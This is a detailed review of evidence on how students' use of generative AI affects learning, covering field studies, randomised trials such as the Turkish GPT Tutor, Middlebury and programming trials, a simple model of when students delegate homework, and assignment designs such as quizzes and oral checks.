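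Rismanchian and colleagues also couldn't check whether the students who delegated their practice later failed questions, because the placement test and the homework records come from different groups of students. The results on graph problems make a general decline in mathematics an unlikely explanation, but a decline in reading would lower scores on word problems more than on graph problems. Weaker reading combined with AI use on unsupervised tests could produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers, even if delegating practice did no harm. The Chinese study makes that less plausible as a full explanation, since it found losses among students who took up AI and not among classmates who didn't.

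Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth, Sina Rismanchian, has been an intern there. It isn't obvious which result the company would prefer, because the findings suggest that students benefit less from practising on its platform than they used to, but could also help it sell supervised tests and problems that are harder to delegate to AI. The researchers will share anonymised data on request, so others can check the analysis.

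### Differences between younger and older students

The two studies report different age patterns, but they also count different students and measure different outcomes. In China, students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older students, while on ALEKS, middle schoolers changed their habits much less than high school and college students did. The Chinese figures are losses per student who took up AI, whereas the ALEKS figures are averages over all students, including those who never used AI. Younger students may delegate less often but lose more when they do. The ALEKS figures by age also measure only time spent, and only college placement tests measured what students remembered.

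This matters for where schools set an age limit. New York's moratorium stops at the end of 8th grade, so it doesn't cover the high school and college students who show the clearest signs of delegation on ALEKS. The Chinese results are a reason to worry about 12- to 14-year-olds too. There is little evidence either way for primary school children, because the Chinese study left them out and the Grade 5 estimate from ALEKS is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall in time spent.

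## What experiments show about learning with and without AI

In randomised trials, unlike in the Chinese and ALEKS studies, researchers randomly choose which participants may use AI, so the groups should differ only by chance in ability, motivation and help at home. After studying or practising, everyone takes the same test without AI. Participants who had been allowed to use AI scored lower than the rest in some trials, higher in others and about the same in a few.

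### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school worked on practice problems in maths classes. One group could use GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of the solution. A control group had no AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to the abstract that Downes quotes in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. All the students then took an exam without AI.

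| Tool during practice | Practice scores, relative to no AI | Exam scores, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | up 48% | down 17% (0.19 SD) |
| GPT Tutor | up 127% | almost unchanged (down 0.01 SD) |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converted the results to standard deviations to compare them with other trials. The loss from GPT Base looks smaller in standard deviations than as a percentage. Exam scores in the control group averaged roughly 31 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 28, so students with GPT Base lost about 5 points. That would move a median student to about the 42nd percentile.

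Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned only about as much as students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented harm to learning.

Bastani and colleagues say that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on AI this way may never build the skills they need to use it well.

### Allowing or forbidding ChatGPT for 35 minutes

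Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, in spring 2025. It comes closest to testing a rule a teacher might set, because they let one group use any generative AI and banned it for the other. They didn't customise a chatbot or make anyone use one.

The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words. Both groups had an introductory text and could search the web. They then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they came back for ten more questions and another essay, again without AI. The researchers hadn't told them to expect either.

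Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the immediate test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher than the control group's average of 50.0%. The later result has a p-value of 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Both gains are small in absolute terms, at less than half a question per student.

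Only about two-thirds of the students with permission used their ChatGPT accounts. The figures above therefore measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not students used it. For students who used AI because the rules allowed it, the researchers estimate gains of 0.41 SD immediately and 0.30 SD a week later.

Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group were almost 10 percentage points more likely to admit using unauthorised help on the immediate test. Excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, while excluding only those whom proctors caught cuts it to 0.24 SD. Nobody reported cheating on the test a week later and proctors saw none, so that result is less likely to be inflated by cheating, though it is also less statistically certain.

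The essays showed a similar pattern. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but AI had written some of the text. The essays the same students wrote unaided a week later were still 0.24 SD better (p = 0.083).

Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. The tests covered facts and concepts, so the extra reading may explain part of the gain.

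Students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Students in the AI group guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the actual effect.

### Tutoring users and delegators at Middlebury

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations:

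| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring use | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Tutoring use and delegation | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Delegation | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who only delegated the writing to AI handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they showed no gain in learning. Those who used AI as a tutor kept most of their gain. This would be expected if students learn from explanations but not from text they haven't written.

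But Contractor and Reyes randomised permission to use AI, not how students used it, and those who chose only to delegate may have cared less about the topic to begin with. Five of these seven students were men, compared with about a quarter of the tutoring users, so the groups weren't alike. Seven students are also far too few for a reliable average. The 95% confidence interval for their score a week later runs from about 1 SD below the control group to 0.5 SD above it. The 20 students who both delegated and used AI for tutoring did at least as well as those who used it only for tutoring, so the table doesn't support the idea that even a little delegation cancels the benefit of explanations.

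### Studying Esperanto with a chatbot

A larger trial with a similar time limit found no gain. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) randomly assigned 572 participants to study with only a web browser, with AI, or with AI and written advice on using it to learn. Contractor and Reyes add that the participants were University of Nottingham students, who had a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes for practice questions. They then took a 15-question exam without AI, with a reward for correct answers.

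Students with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD higher than the control group, and those who also had advice scored 0.12 SD lower. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions, so talking to the chatbot seems to have replaced some practice. Within the AI groups, students who pasted the practice questions into the chatbot completed more of them but did worse on the exam.

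Middlebury's students gained and Nottingham's didn't, possibly because the AI replaced different kinds of work. At Middlebury, students wrote less and read more about a topic, then took a factual test on it. At Nottingham, they gave up practice in a new language, which was probably the best preparation for the exam. The two trials differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible guess.

### Giving up when the AI disappears

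Students who use AI may also become less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution in advance, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

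The later experiments followed the same plan, with a short test beforehand. These are the results on the last three problems, when nobody had AI:

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

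The first experiment exaggerates the harm, so the repeat gives a better estimate for fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The researchers fixed this in the repeat by screening participants with a test taken before anyone had AI. The loss fell from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

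In the repeat, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower score, because the people who did so could already have been less able or less motivated than those who asked for hints. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the control group. Since the AI can't have taught them anything, they must have been more able or more motivated in some way that the short test beforehand didn't detect.

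The participants were also adults who received flat pay, already knew some fractions, and had no reason to care about the last three problems. A student with an upcoming exam has more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied more experienced learners who had more to learn. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

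The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 SD, p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17% of the marks, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes deciding what to ask the assistant and typing it.

The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised this skill. This is good evidence that students learn by getting things wrong, at least when they know enough to recover. More experienced programmers also learned less when they used AI.

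Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. Those who only asked about concepts, or who had the AI explain the code it wrote, averaged at least 65% on the quiz. Those who had the AI do all the coding averaged 39%. People who repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code did worst, at 24%, and were also the slowest. They asked many questions, but mostly to get the code working. Each group had between two and seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these averages have the same weaknesses as the comparison at Middlebury.

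Both researchers did this work at or with Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result ran against the company's commercial interest.

### A tutor built for one physics course

The most favourable result comes from Harvard, where Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a class in an introductory physics course. Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, reports that the 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems together and get feedback from the teacher. One of the researchers, Kelly Miller, also told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught".

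The tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot. KQED reports that it encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin had also supplied it with the feedback he planned to give in class for the same activities. It took students through the work one step at a time and didn't give them full solutions.

This experiment shows that a student at home can learn a great deal from AI when a teacher has planned the lesson. It doesn't show what happens when students use ChatGPT for an ordinary problem set. The comparison group attended a class rather than doing homework without AI. The researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce hard material, which would free class time for harder work.

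### The average of 14 trials

Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other randomised trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test unaided. Across these 14, which include the Turkish and Nottingham trials, students who had learned with AI scored an average of 0.19 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Their criteria excluded trials that compared AI with another form of teaching, such as the Harvard trial, and trials on professionals or the general public, such as Shen and Tamkin's with programmers and Liu and colleagues' with online adults.

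On average, students in these trials learned somewhat more with AI (0.19 SD), which is evidence against the claim that AI always reduces learning. But the averaging method assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial, so the effect in any one course may be larger or smaller than this average.

Only four of the 14 trials analysed more than 500 students, and their results differ. In Nigeria, secondary students who practised English with a chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions gained 0.24 SD. (The World Bank's figure of 0.31 SD is probably higher because it also counts AI and digital skills, which the programme taught directly.) In Sierra Leone, maths classes that used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half their weekly lessons gained 0.26 SD. The Turkish and Nottingham trials gave some students an ordinary chatbot; the Turkish trial found a loss and the Nottingham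 trial found no effect. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone the AI was part of teaching that schools had organised, so those gains are weak evidence of what a student would learn alone with ChatGPT at home.

The three largest gains, from 0.52 to 0.86 SD, all came from trials with fewer than 200 students. Two of these trials trained dental students, and the third gave engineering students a structured way of writing requests. Small trials produce extreme results more often than large ones. If researchers are also less likely to publish small trials that find nothing, the average is too high.

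### Time spent and learning per minute

How much a student learns from homework depends on how long they work and how much they learn per minute, and AI can change both. Contractor and Reyes tried to measure only the learning per minute by giving everyone the same 35 minutes in a room with little else to do, whereas a student at home can stop after finishing early.

Their results give a rough idea of how the two might balance. Students without AI got 30.6% of questions right before studying and 56.3% afterwards, a rise of 25.7 points. AI added 7.2 points, or 28% more learning in the same time. By the following week the control group's rise had shrunk to 19.4 points and the advantage from AI to 3.9, or 20% more. (The tests used different questions, so these percentages are approximate.)

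Suppose students learned 28% more per minute of homework with AI, and that learning rose in proportion to time. In the Chinese county, students without AI spent 64 minutes on an assignment, and AI users spent 45. The AI users would need 50 minutes to learn as much as the others, so they would learn about 10% less. If the gain per minute were 20%, as it was after a week at Middlebury, they would need 53 minutes and would learn about 16% less. AI can therefore increase learning in the laboratory and still reduce it at home, where students who use it spend less time. Contractor and Reyes don't think their results mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

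Harvard's students learned more in less time with an AI tutor that kept them working, so less time doesn't have to mean less learning. Lost time also can't explain every drop in learning. Shen and Tamkin's programmers saved no significant time with AI and still learned less. In China, exam scores fell by more than the lost minutes alone could explain. Many students there must also have learned less per minute, as one would expect if they spent some of that time copying.

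Differences in what participants were trying to achieve may largely explain why learning per minute rose at Middlebury and fell elsewhere. Staff at Middlebury told students that their main task was to learn the topic, and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues offered no reward for correct answers. Ordinary homework is often closer to the last two studies, because students get credit right away for finishing the work, while the exam is months away. In Contractor and Reyes's model of delegation, students likewise delegate more when they place less value on learning.

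None of these trials changed only the goal, so this remains a hypothesis. The Turkish students were practising in their own maths classes and still learned less with the plain chatbot, so working at school isn't enough to prevent the harm.

### Who took part, and for how long

Many of these participants were unlike a typical student doing homework. Middlebury's volunteers had an average college grade of 3.68 out of 4, and Harvard is even more selective. Such students may be unusually willing to ask for explanations rather than answers. The programmers were mostly aged 25 to 35. The youngest participants in the 14 pooled trials were 10, so this evidence doesn't cover younger children.

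Studies also differ on which students gain. Franco and colleagues found that women with high grades benefited most from AI with written advice, while men and students with low grades gained less or did worse. At Middlebury, AI mainly helped students in the middle of the range of scores. In the Chinese county, the strongest students lost the most. Results for subgroups are less reliable than averages because they rest on fewer people, and comparing many groups can turn up differences by chance. For now, these results don't support a rule allowing AI only for strong students or only for weak ones.

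Most of the trials tested students soon after they used AI. Results might differ later, because the ranking of two study methods can reverse within days, as it did when Roediger and Karpicke compared rereading with recall. One small trial in the pool suggests that later testing could favour AI. It taught 69 children and teenagers to program. Those who had used AI did no better than the others at first, but scored 0.41 SD higher on one test a week later, a difference that was only marginally significant. At Middlebury, the gain shrank over a week. In China, the losses took about six months to reach their full size, which is longer than any of these trials lasted.

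Short trials can also end before students get used to a tool. Students may work harder with an unfamiliar tutor, which could have improved the Harvard tutor's results. Novelty is a weaker explanation for the gains at Middlebury, where more than 80% of students already used AI. With experience, students might learn to ask better questions or get better at avoiding the work.

These experiments also used old models. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, while Shen and Tamkin and the Middlebury trial used GPT-4o, and current models are far better. A newer model makes fewer mistakes when it explains a proof, but it is also more likely to give a student a perfect answer to copy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4, or between short and long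 interventions. That is mildly reassuring about using older results, but neither version could do as much of a student's work as today's models can. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of skill with coding agents, which need far fewer instructions from the user.

A better trial would randomly allow or forbid AI on ordinary homework for a whole term, let students decide how long to work, and then test them under supervision. The hard part would be keeping the control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first online pilot, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another platform, where they could record everyone's screen.

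## How the design of an assignment changes what students learn

Teachers have little control over how much a student cares about a subject, but they decide what earns marks. Contractor and Reyes show why this matters in a mathematical model that accompanies their Middlebury trial. The student in the model values both knowledge and the quality of the essay she hands in. Without AI, she can produce a good essay only by reading and writing, so even a student who cares only about her grade learns something.

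A student who uses AI as a tutor can learn more from each hour of reading. If she instead hands in an essay that AI wrote, its quality doesn't depend on how much she works, so extra effort no longer improves her grade. How much she studies then depends only on how much she values the knowledge for other reasons.

### A simplified version of the model

The full model separates research from writing and puts a value on the time that delegation saves. This simplified version has only one kind of effort, and the numbers are invented. A student chooses her effort *e* to maximise

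*aK* + *bQ* − *e*²/2

Here *K* is the knowledge she gains and *Q* is the quality of the homework she submits. The weight *a* covers every reason she has to want knowledge, from curiosity to marks on an unaided test. The weight *b* is what she gains from better homework, mainly its mark. The last term is the burden of effort, which rises faster the harder she works.

A student's knowledge is *K* = *me*, where *e* is her effort and *m* is how much she learns per unit of effort. The quality of her homework, *Q*, equals *K* if she does it herself and a fixed number *q* if AI does it.

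When she does her own work, her best choice is *e* = (*a* + *b*)*m*, which gives *K* = (*a* + *b*)*m*². When she delegates, the homework mark no longer depends on her effort, so she chooses only *e* = *am* and gets *K* = *am*². She delegates when *q* exceeds *m*²(*a* + *b*/2), because her total payoff is then higher than if she did the work herself.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *m* | Knowledge if she does the homework | Knowledge if she delegates | She delegates if *q* exceeds |
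|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| AI, homework counts more | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 5.07 | 1.69 | 3.38 |
| AI, unaided test counts more | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 5.07 | 3.38 | 4.225 |
| AI, larger reward for homework, same reward for the test | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 6.76 | 1.69 | 4.225 |

In the second row, a good AI tutor raises what she learns per unit of effort by 30%. This leads her to work harder too (3.9 units instead of 3), and her knowledge rises from 3 to 5.07. If she delegates, her effort drops to 1.3 and her knowledge to 1.69, little more than half of the 3 she would have reached without AI.

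Her own homework would have had a quality of 5.07, but she delegates as soon as the quality of the AI's work reaches 3.38. She accepts a worse mark because delegating saves her so much effort. So some students who could have done the work well also delegate it.

Moving weight from the homework to an unaided test raises the quality the AI's work must reach before a student delegates, from 3.38 to 4.225. If she does delegate, she still studies for the test and reaches a learning level of 3.38, twice as much as before. This learning level assumes she uses AI as a tutor when she studies. If she doesn't, *m* goes back to 1 and she reaches only 2, less than she would have learned without AI.

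The last row shows that a bigger reward for homework also discourages delegation, as it does in the full model. A student who did the homework without AI would work harder and produce something better, so there would be less to gain from delegating. But a student who delegates anyway learns no more than before. Course weights also have to add up to 100%, so a teacher who gives homework more weight usually has to give the test less, which makes delegation more attractive.

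### What happens as AI improves

Suppose the quality of the AI's homework rises from 3 to 5. At 3, the student does her own work under either set of weights. At 4, she delegates only if the homework counts for more than the test. At 5, she delegates in both cases. When she switches, her knowledge falls all at once from 5.07 to 1.69 if the homework counts for more, or to 3.38 if the test does. Further improvements in the AI's homework don't change what she learns, because she has already stopped working for the homework mark.

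A chatbot's answer to an ordinary problem set now often earns close to full marks, so for many students the weights probably can't prevent delegation any more. They still affect how much a student who delegates will study for the test. Better AI may also be a better tutor, which would discourage delegation. If *m* rose to 1.5, the student in the second row wouldn't delegate until *q* passed 4.5. So in this model, better chatbots don't always lead to more delegation.

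The Middlebury data fit the model loosely. Students who only delegated spent about 15% less time on the assignment than those who used ChatGPT only as a tutor, and 32% less time on reading and searching. But only seven students did this, and they had scored higher than the tutoring users on the test before the assignment. The researchers can explain the higher scores by assuming that better-prepared students get better essays out of AI. They could also have used the model to explain the opposite result, with weaker students delegating more, so this result hardly tests the model.

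The model also assumes that the student weighs a distant exam correctly and knows how much she is learning. Real students often misjudge both, which is a reason to hold small unaided tests soon after each assignment instead of relying on one final exam.

### Teaching students to use AI as a tutor

A teacher can try to change how students use the tool instead of changing the marks. Contractor and Reyes found six randomised trials in which all the students compared had the same AI, but researchers steered some of them towards learning with it. Steering raised later test scores in four of the trials, including the Turkish one, where students with the hint-giving version scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the plain chatbot. Students given Franco and colleagues' written advice pasted questions into the chatbot less, but their exam scores did not rise.

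The most realistic of the other four, *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), took place in a compulsory econometrics course at a selective Chilean university. The course had a custom version of ChatGPT that drew on ten semesters of its lecture notes, problem sets and exams. Before the midterm, a random third of 303 students received three messages encouraging them to use it. Before the final, a new random half of 289 students received three emails on how to use it. The emails told them to work through problems step by step with the assistant, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and advised them to check its answers.

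The first set of messages raised use of the assistant by 11 percentage points but had no clear effect on midterm scores (+0.05 SD). The second set raised final exam scores by 0.22 SD and the share of students passing the exam by 12.8 percentage points, from 65%. Among business students, whose exam had both open and multiple-choice questions, the whole gain came from the open questions, which required written reasoning. Their multiple-choice scores barely changed. These benefits are large for three emails, although the intervention also required building the assistant.

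The two trials don't quite establish Gallegos's conclusion that guidance matters more than adoption. In the first trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of encouragement alone runs from about −0.17 to +0.28 SD, so encouragement could have helped as much as guidance did. The guidance emails also raised use of the assistant by 11 points, so students used it more as well as differently. In the comparison group, 35% said they had seen the guidance too, many of them through friends, so the measured effect of guidance is probably too small.

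*The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a laboratory study. It taught basic construction concepts to undergraduates at Michigan Technological University who had never studied the subject. All the students read the same slides. Then one group reread them, another asked an AI whatever they liked, and a third used five set prompts with the same AI on each topic, asking for a short explanation, the most important points, a real example, a concept students often confuse with the topic, and the most common misconception.

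Students who used the set requests scored 12.4 out of 18 on open questions, compared with 10.5 for those who used AI freely and 9.7 for those who reread. Multiple-choice scores didn't differ significantly. Over the whole test, students with the set requests scored 0.78 SD higher than those who used AI freely.

That figure is probably too high. The researchers dropped students with incomplete answers, 8 of 37 from the guided group and 4 of 37 from the free-use group. If weaker students were more likely to leave questions blank, the guided group lost more of them, which would raise its average. The test also came straight after the review. Hou and colleagues base the five steps on a theory that students learn by organising ideas themselves, but the set requests have the AI do most of the organising. The guided students may simply have read better explanations than those who had to think of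 their own questions.

Another way to steer students is to have them produce something of their own while they use AI. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues tested this with 14- and 15-year-olds at seven English schools and analysed results for 344 of them. Each student studied two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. They used only a chatbot for one passage and took notes on the other, either with or without the chatbot. Three days later they took a surprise test.

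Pupils remembered and understood more of the passage they had taken notes on, whether or not they also had the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes report that taking notes as well as using the chatbot raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. The gain is small, but the method requires almost nothing from the teacher. Most pupils still preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it had helped them more. No group only read the passages, so the study doesn't show whether the chatbot was better or worse than no help.

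### A hint-giving tutor that made no difference

The sixth trial compared ChatGPT with Iris, a programming tutor from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that gives hints instead of solutions. Bassner and colleagues gave students in an introductory course a 90-minute exercise on running calculations in parallel. The team's own summary, Iris' *Study Results*, reports these average scores on the exercise for the 275 students they analysed:

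| Tool | Exercise score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% |
| Iris | 58% |
| No AI | 30% |

All three groups learned something, but the knowledge test showed no significant difference between them. Students thought ChatGPT was easier to use and more helpful than Iris. Both tools reduced frustration by about the same amount, but only Iris left students significantly more motivated than those without AI.

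TUM's web page about the trial, *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, argues that unrestricted AI may undermine the struggle students need for deeper learning, while a carefully built tutor can avoid this. The Turkish trial supports that view, but this one doesn't, because students with ChatGPT learned about as much as everyone else. It may have missed a modest difference, since only 275 of 452 participants remained after quality checks, and a single 90-minute session gives students little time to fall behind.

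In three of the four successful trials (Chile, Michigan and England), students were studying for a test or reading a text and had nothing to hand in that AI could have written for them. The guidance therefore raised the model's *m* in situations where delegation earned no marks, which limits what these trials imply for homework. A student with a graded essay due may ignore the same advice. Guidance on using AI is a promising and inexpensive addition to ungraded practice, but there is little evidence that it would prevent delegation on graded work.

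### Basing the homework mark on what students know

A more direct remedy for graded work is to give the homework's marks for a short unaided test on the same material. In the model, effort then earns the full reward of *a* + *b* again, whoever wrote the submission, so the student in the example has reason to reach 5.07 even if *q* is very high. This is a structural change, as the Australian assessment researchers use the term, but it is small enough for one teacher to make alone.

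Several formats work roughly like this, and they differ a good deal in cost. These are illustrative estimates of the extra staff time for one assignment in a class of 100:

| Format | Assumption | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Written quiz on the homework | 2 hours to write, 3 minutes to mark each | 7 hours |
| Oral questions for everyone | 12 minutes each, including notes | 20 hours |
| Oral questions for a random fifth | 12 minutes each, including notes | 4 hours |
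| Drafts and process records | 10 minutes to read each | 17 hours |
| Writing in class | Same marking as a take-home essay | One or two lessons |
| Task that requires AI | Designing it and trying it on current chatbots | A few hours every term |

### Written quizzes on the homework

*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (Chung, 2026) describes a course at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan that allowed AI on all programming assignments and then tested students on them. Most assignments fell from 5% of the grade to 2%, and a supervised, closed-book quiz worth 5% or 10% followed soon after the deadline. Questions asked students to describe their own algorithm, fill in missing lines, explain specific lines of code, or give the output of a piece of code.

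Students reported how much of each assignment AI had written, and Chung compared these reports with their quiz scores. The correlations were all close to zero (between −0.16 and 0.13), which Chung takes as preliminary evidence that allowing AI did no harm when quizzes tested students' understanding.

This is very weak evidence. The course had 14 students, 13 of them postgraduates. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could miss even a fairly strong relationship. Students reported their own AI use to the person who taught and graded them. Most importantly, no group took the course without the quizzes or without AI, so the study can't show how either one affected learning. The quizzes were meant to motivate students to read and understand their code, and all but one student agreed that they had.

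Other research gives better reasons to expect quizzes to work. Roediger and Karpicke found that recalling material strengthens memory of it, so taking a quiz can help students learn as well as test what they know. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who had AI write code and then explain it did fairly well on a test they took without AI. A student who has AI do an assignment and then studies the result for a quiz would be doing much the same.

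A quiz fails when its questions are too easy to prepare for. A student can memorise a chatbot's explanation of lines 40 to 50 of the code without being able to write anything similar. Questions that change the problem slightly, such as how the code would need to change for a new kind of input, are harder to rehearse. Teachers also need new questions every year, and different ones for classes that meet on different days. Chung says the method's only disadvantage is the extra work for the instructor.

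### Oral questions

A teacher who talks to a student can ask a follow-up question about a vague answer, which isn't possible with a written quiz. But talking to every student takes almost three times as long as the quiz in the table, and most teachers couldn't do it for every assignment.

Questioning a random fifth of the class cuts the time to four hours. Over ten assignments, each student would have an 89% chance of being questioned at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The teacher should draw the names after the deadline, so students don't know in advance which assignments they could delegate to AI without being questioned.

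Random oral checks affect incentives less than they might seem to. In the simplified model, if homework counts for more than the test and the oral mark replaces the homework mark for the students selected, a student who delegates to AI learns 2.37, compared with 1.69 without the checks. That is still less than she would learn without AI, because four times out of five she keeps the mark for the AI's work. One conversation would have to count for several assignments to change her behaviour much.

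Oral marks are also harder to make fair. The examiner knows who the student is, some students get harder questions than others, and a nervous student or one speaking a second language may know more than she manages to say. Agreeing on a few standard questions and having a second person listen to some of the conversations would help, but would take more staff time.

### Drafts and records of the work

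Northeastern University suggests that students submit logs of their decisions and memos explaining how they acted on feedback, as well as drafts and chat transcripts. It accepts that this is difficult in large courses.

Such records may be more useful for learning than as proof of who did the work. A teacher who reads an outline two weeks before the deadline can correct a mistake while the student still has time to use the advice. Intermediate deadlines also prevent some last-minute panic, which probably affects whether students delegate work to AI. The Iris paper reports that in interviews after an earlier trial of Iris with 33 students, those under time pressure said they had put efficiency ahead of learning. That trial took place in a laboratory, so it only suggests how a student might act with an essay due the next morning.

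The records become busywork if nobody responds to them. A teacher with 100 students might do better to read one early outline from each student than to collect five documents from each and skim them all at the end.

### Writing and working in class

Students can also do the reading at home, with AI as a tutor if they like, and write in class without it. They still have a reason to read, because the mark depends on what they can write that day. Letting them bring a page of handwritten notes would add the note-taking that helped the English pupils. A student could still copy out and memorise a chatbot's essay, so the teacher should not reveal the exact question until the lesson.

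Assessing students through essays written in class takes up lesson time and gives them less practice at developing a long argument over several days. A history teacher might set two in-class essays a term and keep longer essays as practice, with comments but little or no weight in the grade.

Working in a classroom doesn't by itself show what each student can do. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell that replaced its exams with in-class exercises, weekly projects and a team project. Students did the exercises in groups and got full credit for handing something in. The credit gives them a reason to attend, but the exercises provide little evidence of what any one student knows.

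Pisan then asked the students to design a fair grading policy for a course like theirs. Although their teacher had just abolished exams, most of the seven groups brought back some kind of supervised assessment, and four based roughly 60% to 70% of the grade on proctored or handwritten work. Several wanted to grade homework only on completion. These details come from an AI-written summary of the groups' answers and may not be exact, but the students' conclusion was much the same as the model's.

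### Assignments that require AI

If AI can do the old assignment, a teacher can set one that starts with AI's output. Northeastern University suggests having students find the errors in an AI-written essay or program, improve it, and then apply the same judgement to a similar project of their own.

Pisan set students the puzzle of decoding a sentence from Morse code with no gaps between the letters. They had to guide an AI to write the code rather than write any themselves. They submitted a log of every exchange and a reflection on where their intuition had helped the AI or led it into a dead end. The log counted for more than the answer because Pisan wanted to grade how students directed the tool.

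These tasks give students practice at supervising AI, but they go out of date quickly. A puzzle that takes ten exchanges with one model may take only one with the next. Chatbots are also getting better at judging their own work, as Northeastern University points out, so a student can ask a second chatbot to find the first one's errors. Asking students to defend their criticisms in person would show whether they understand them, but oral questioning takes extra resources.

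Pisan also reports other problems with the course. Students were supposed to build a small language model from scratch so that they would understand the tool they had to use. When time ran short, those lessons went to the team project and model-building became an optional reading. Some students also resented how much the teacher relied on AI for slides, assignments and feedback. One wrote that "it felt like I was being taught by Claude". Another said that seeing the teacher use AI this way made it harder not to do the same. Pisan makes no claims about how much the 46 students learned, so the course illustrates what such assignments involve but isn't evidence that they work.

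### Changing the rule as students advance

The same format needn't suit every year of a degree. Across the courses that Pisan teaches, the rule depends on what each course is for:

| Course | Rule on AI |
|---|---|
| Introductory programming | Barred |
| Data structures | Encouraged on projects, barred from in-class exercises, with exams on pen and paper |
| Upper-level computer systems | Allowed for study and review, but students must work the problems themselves |
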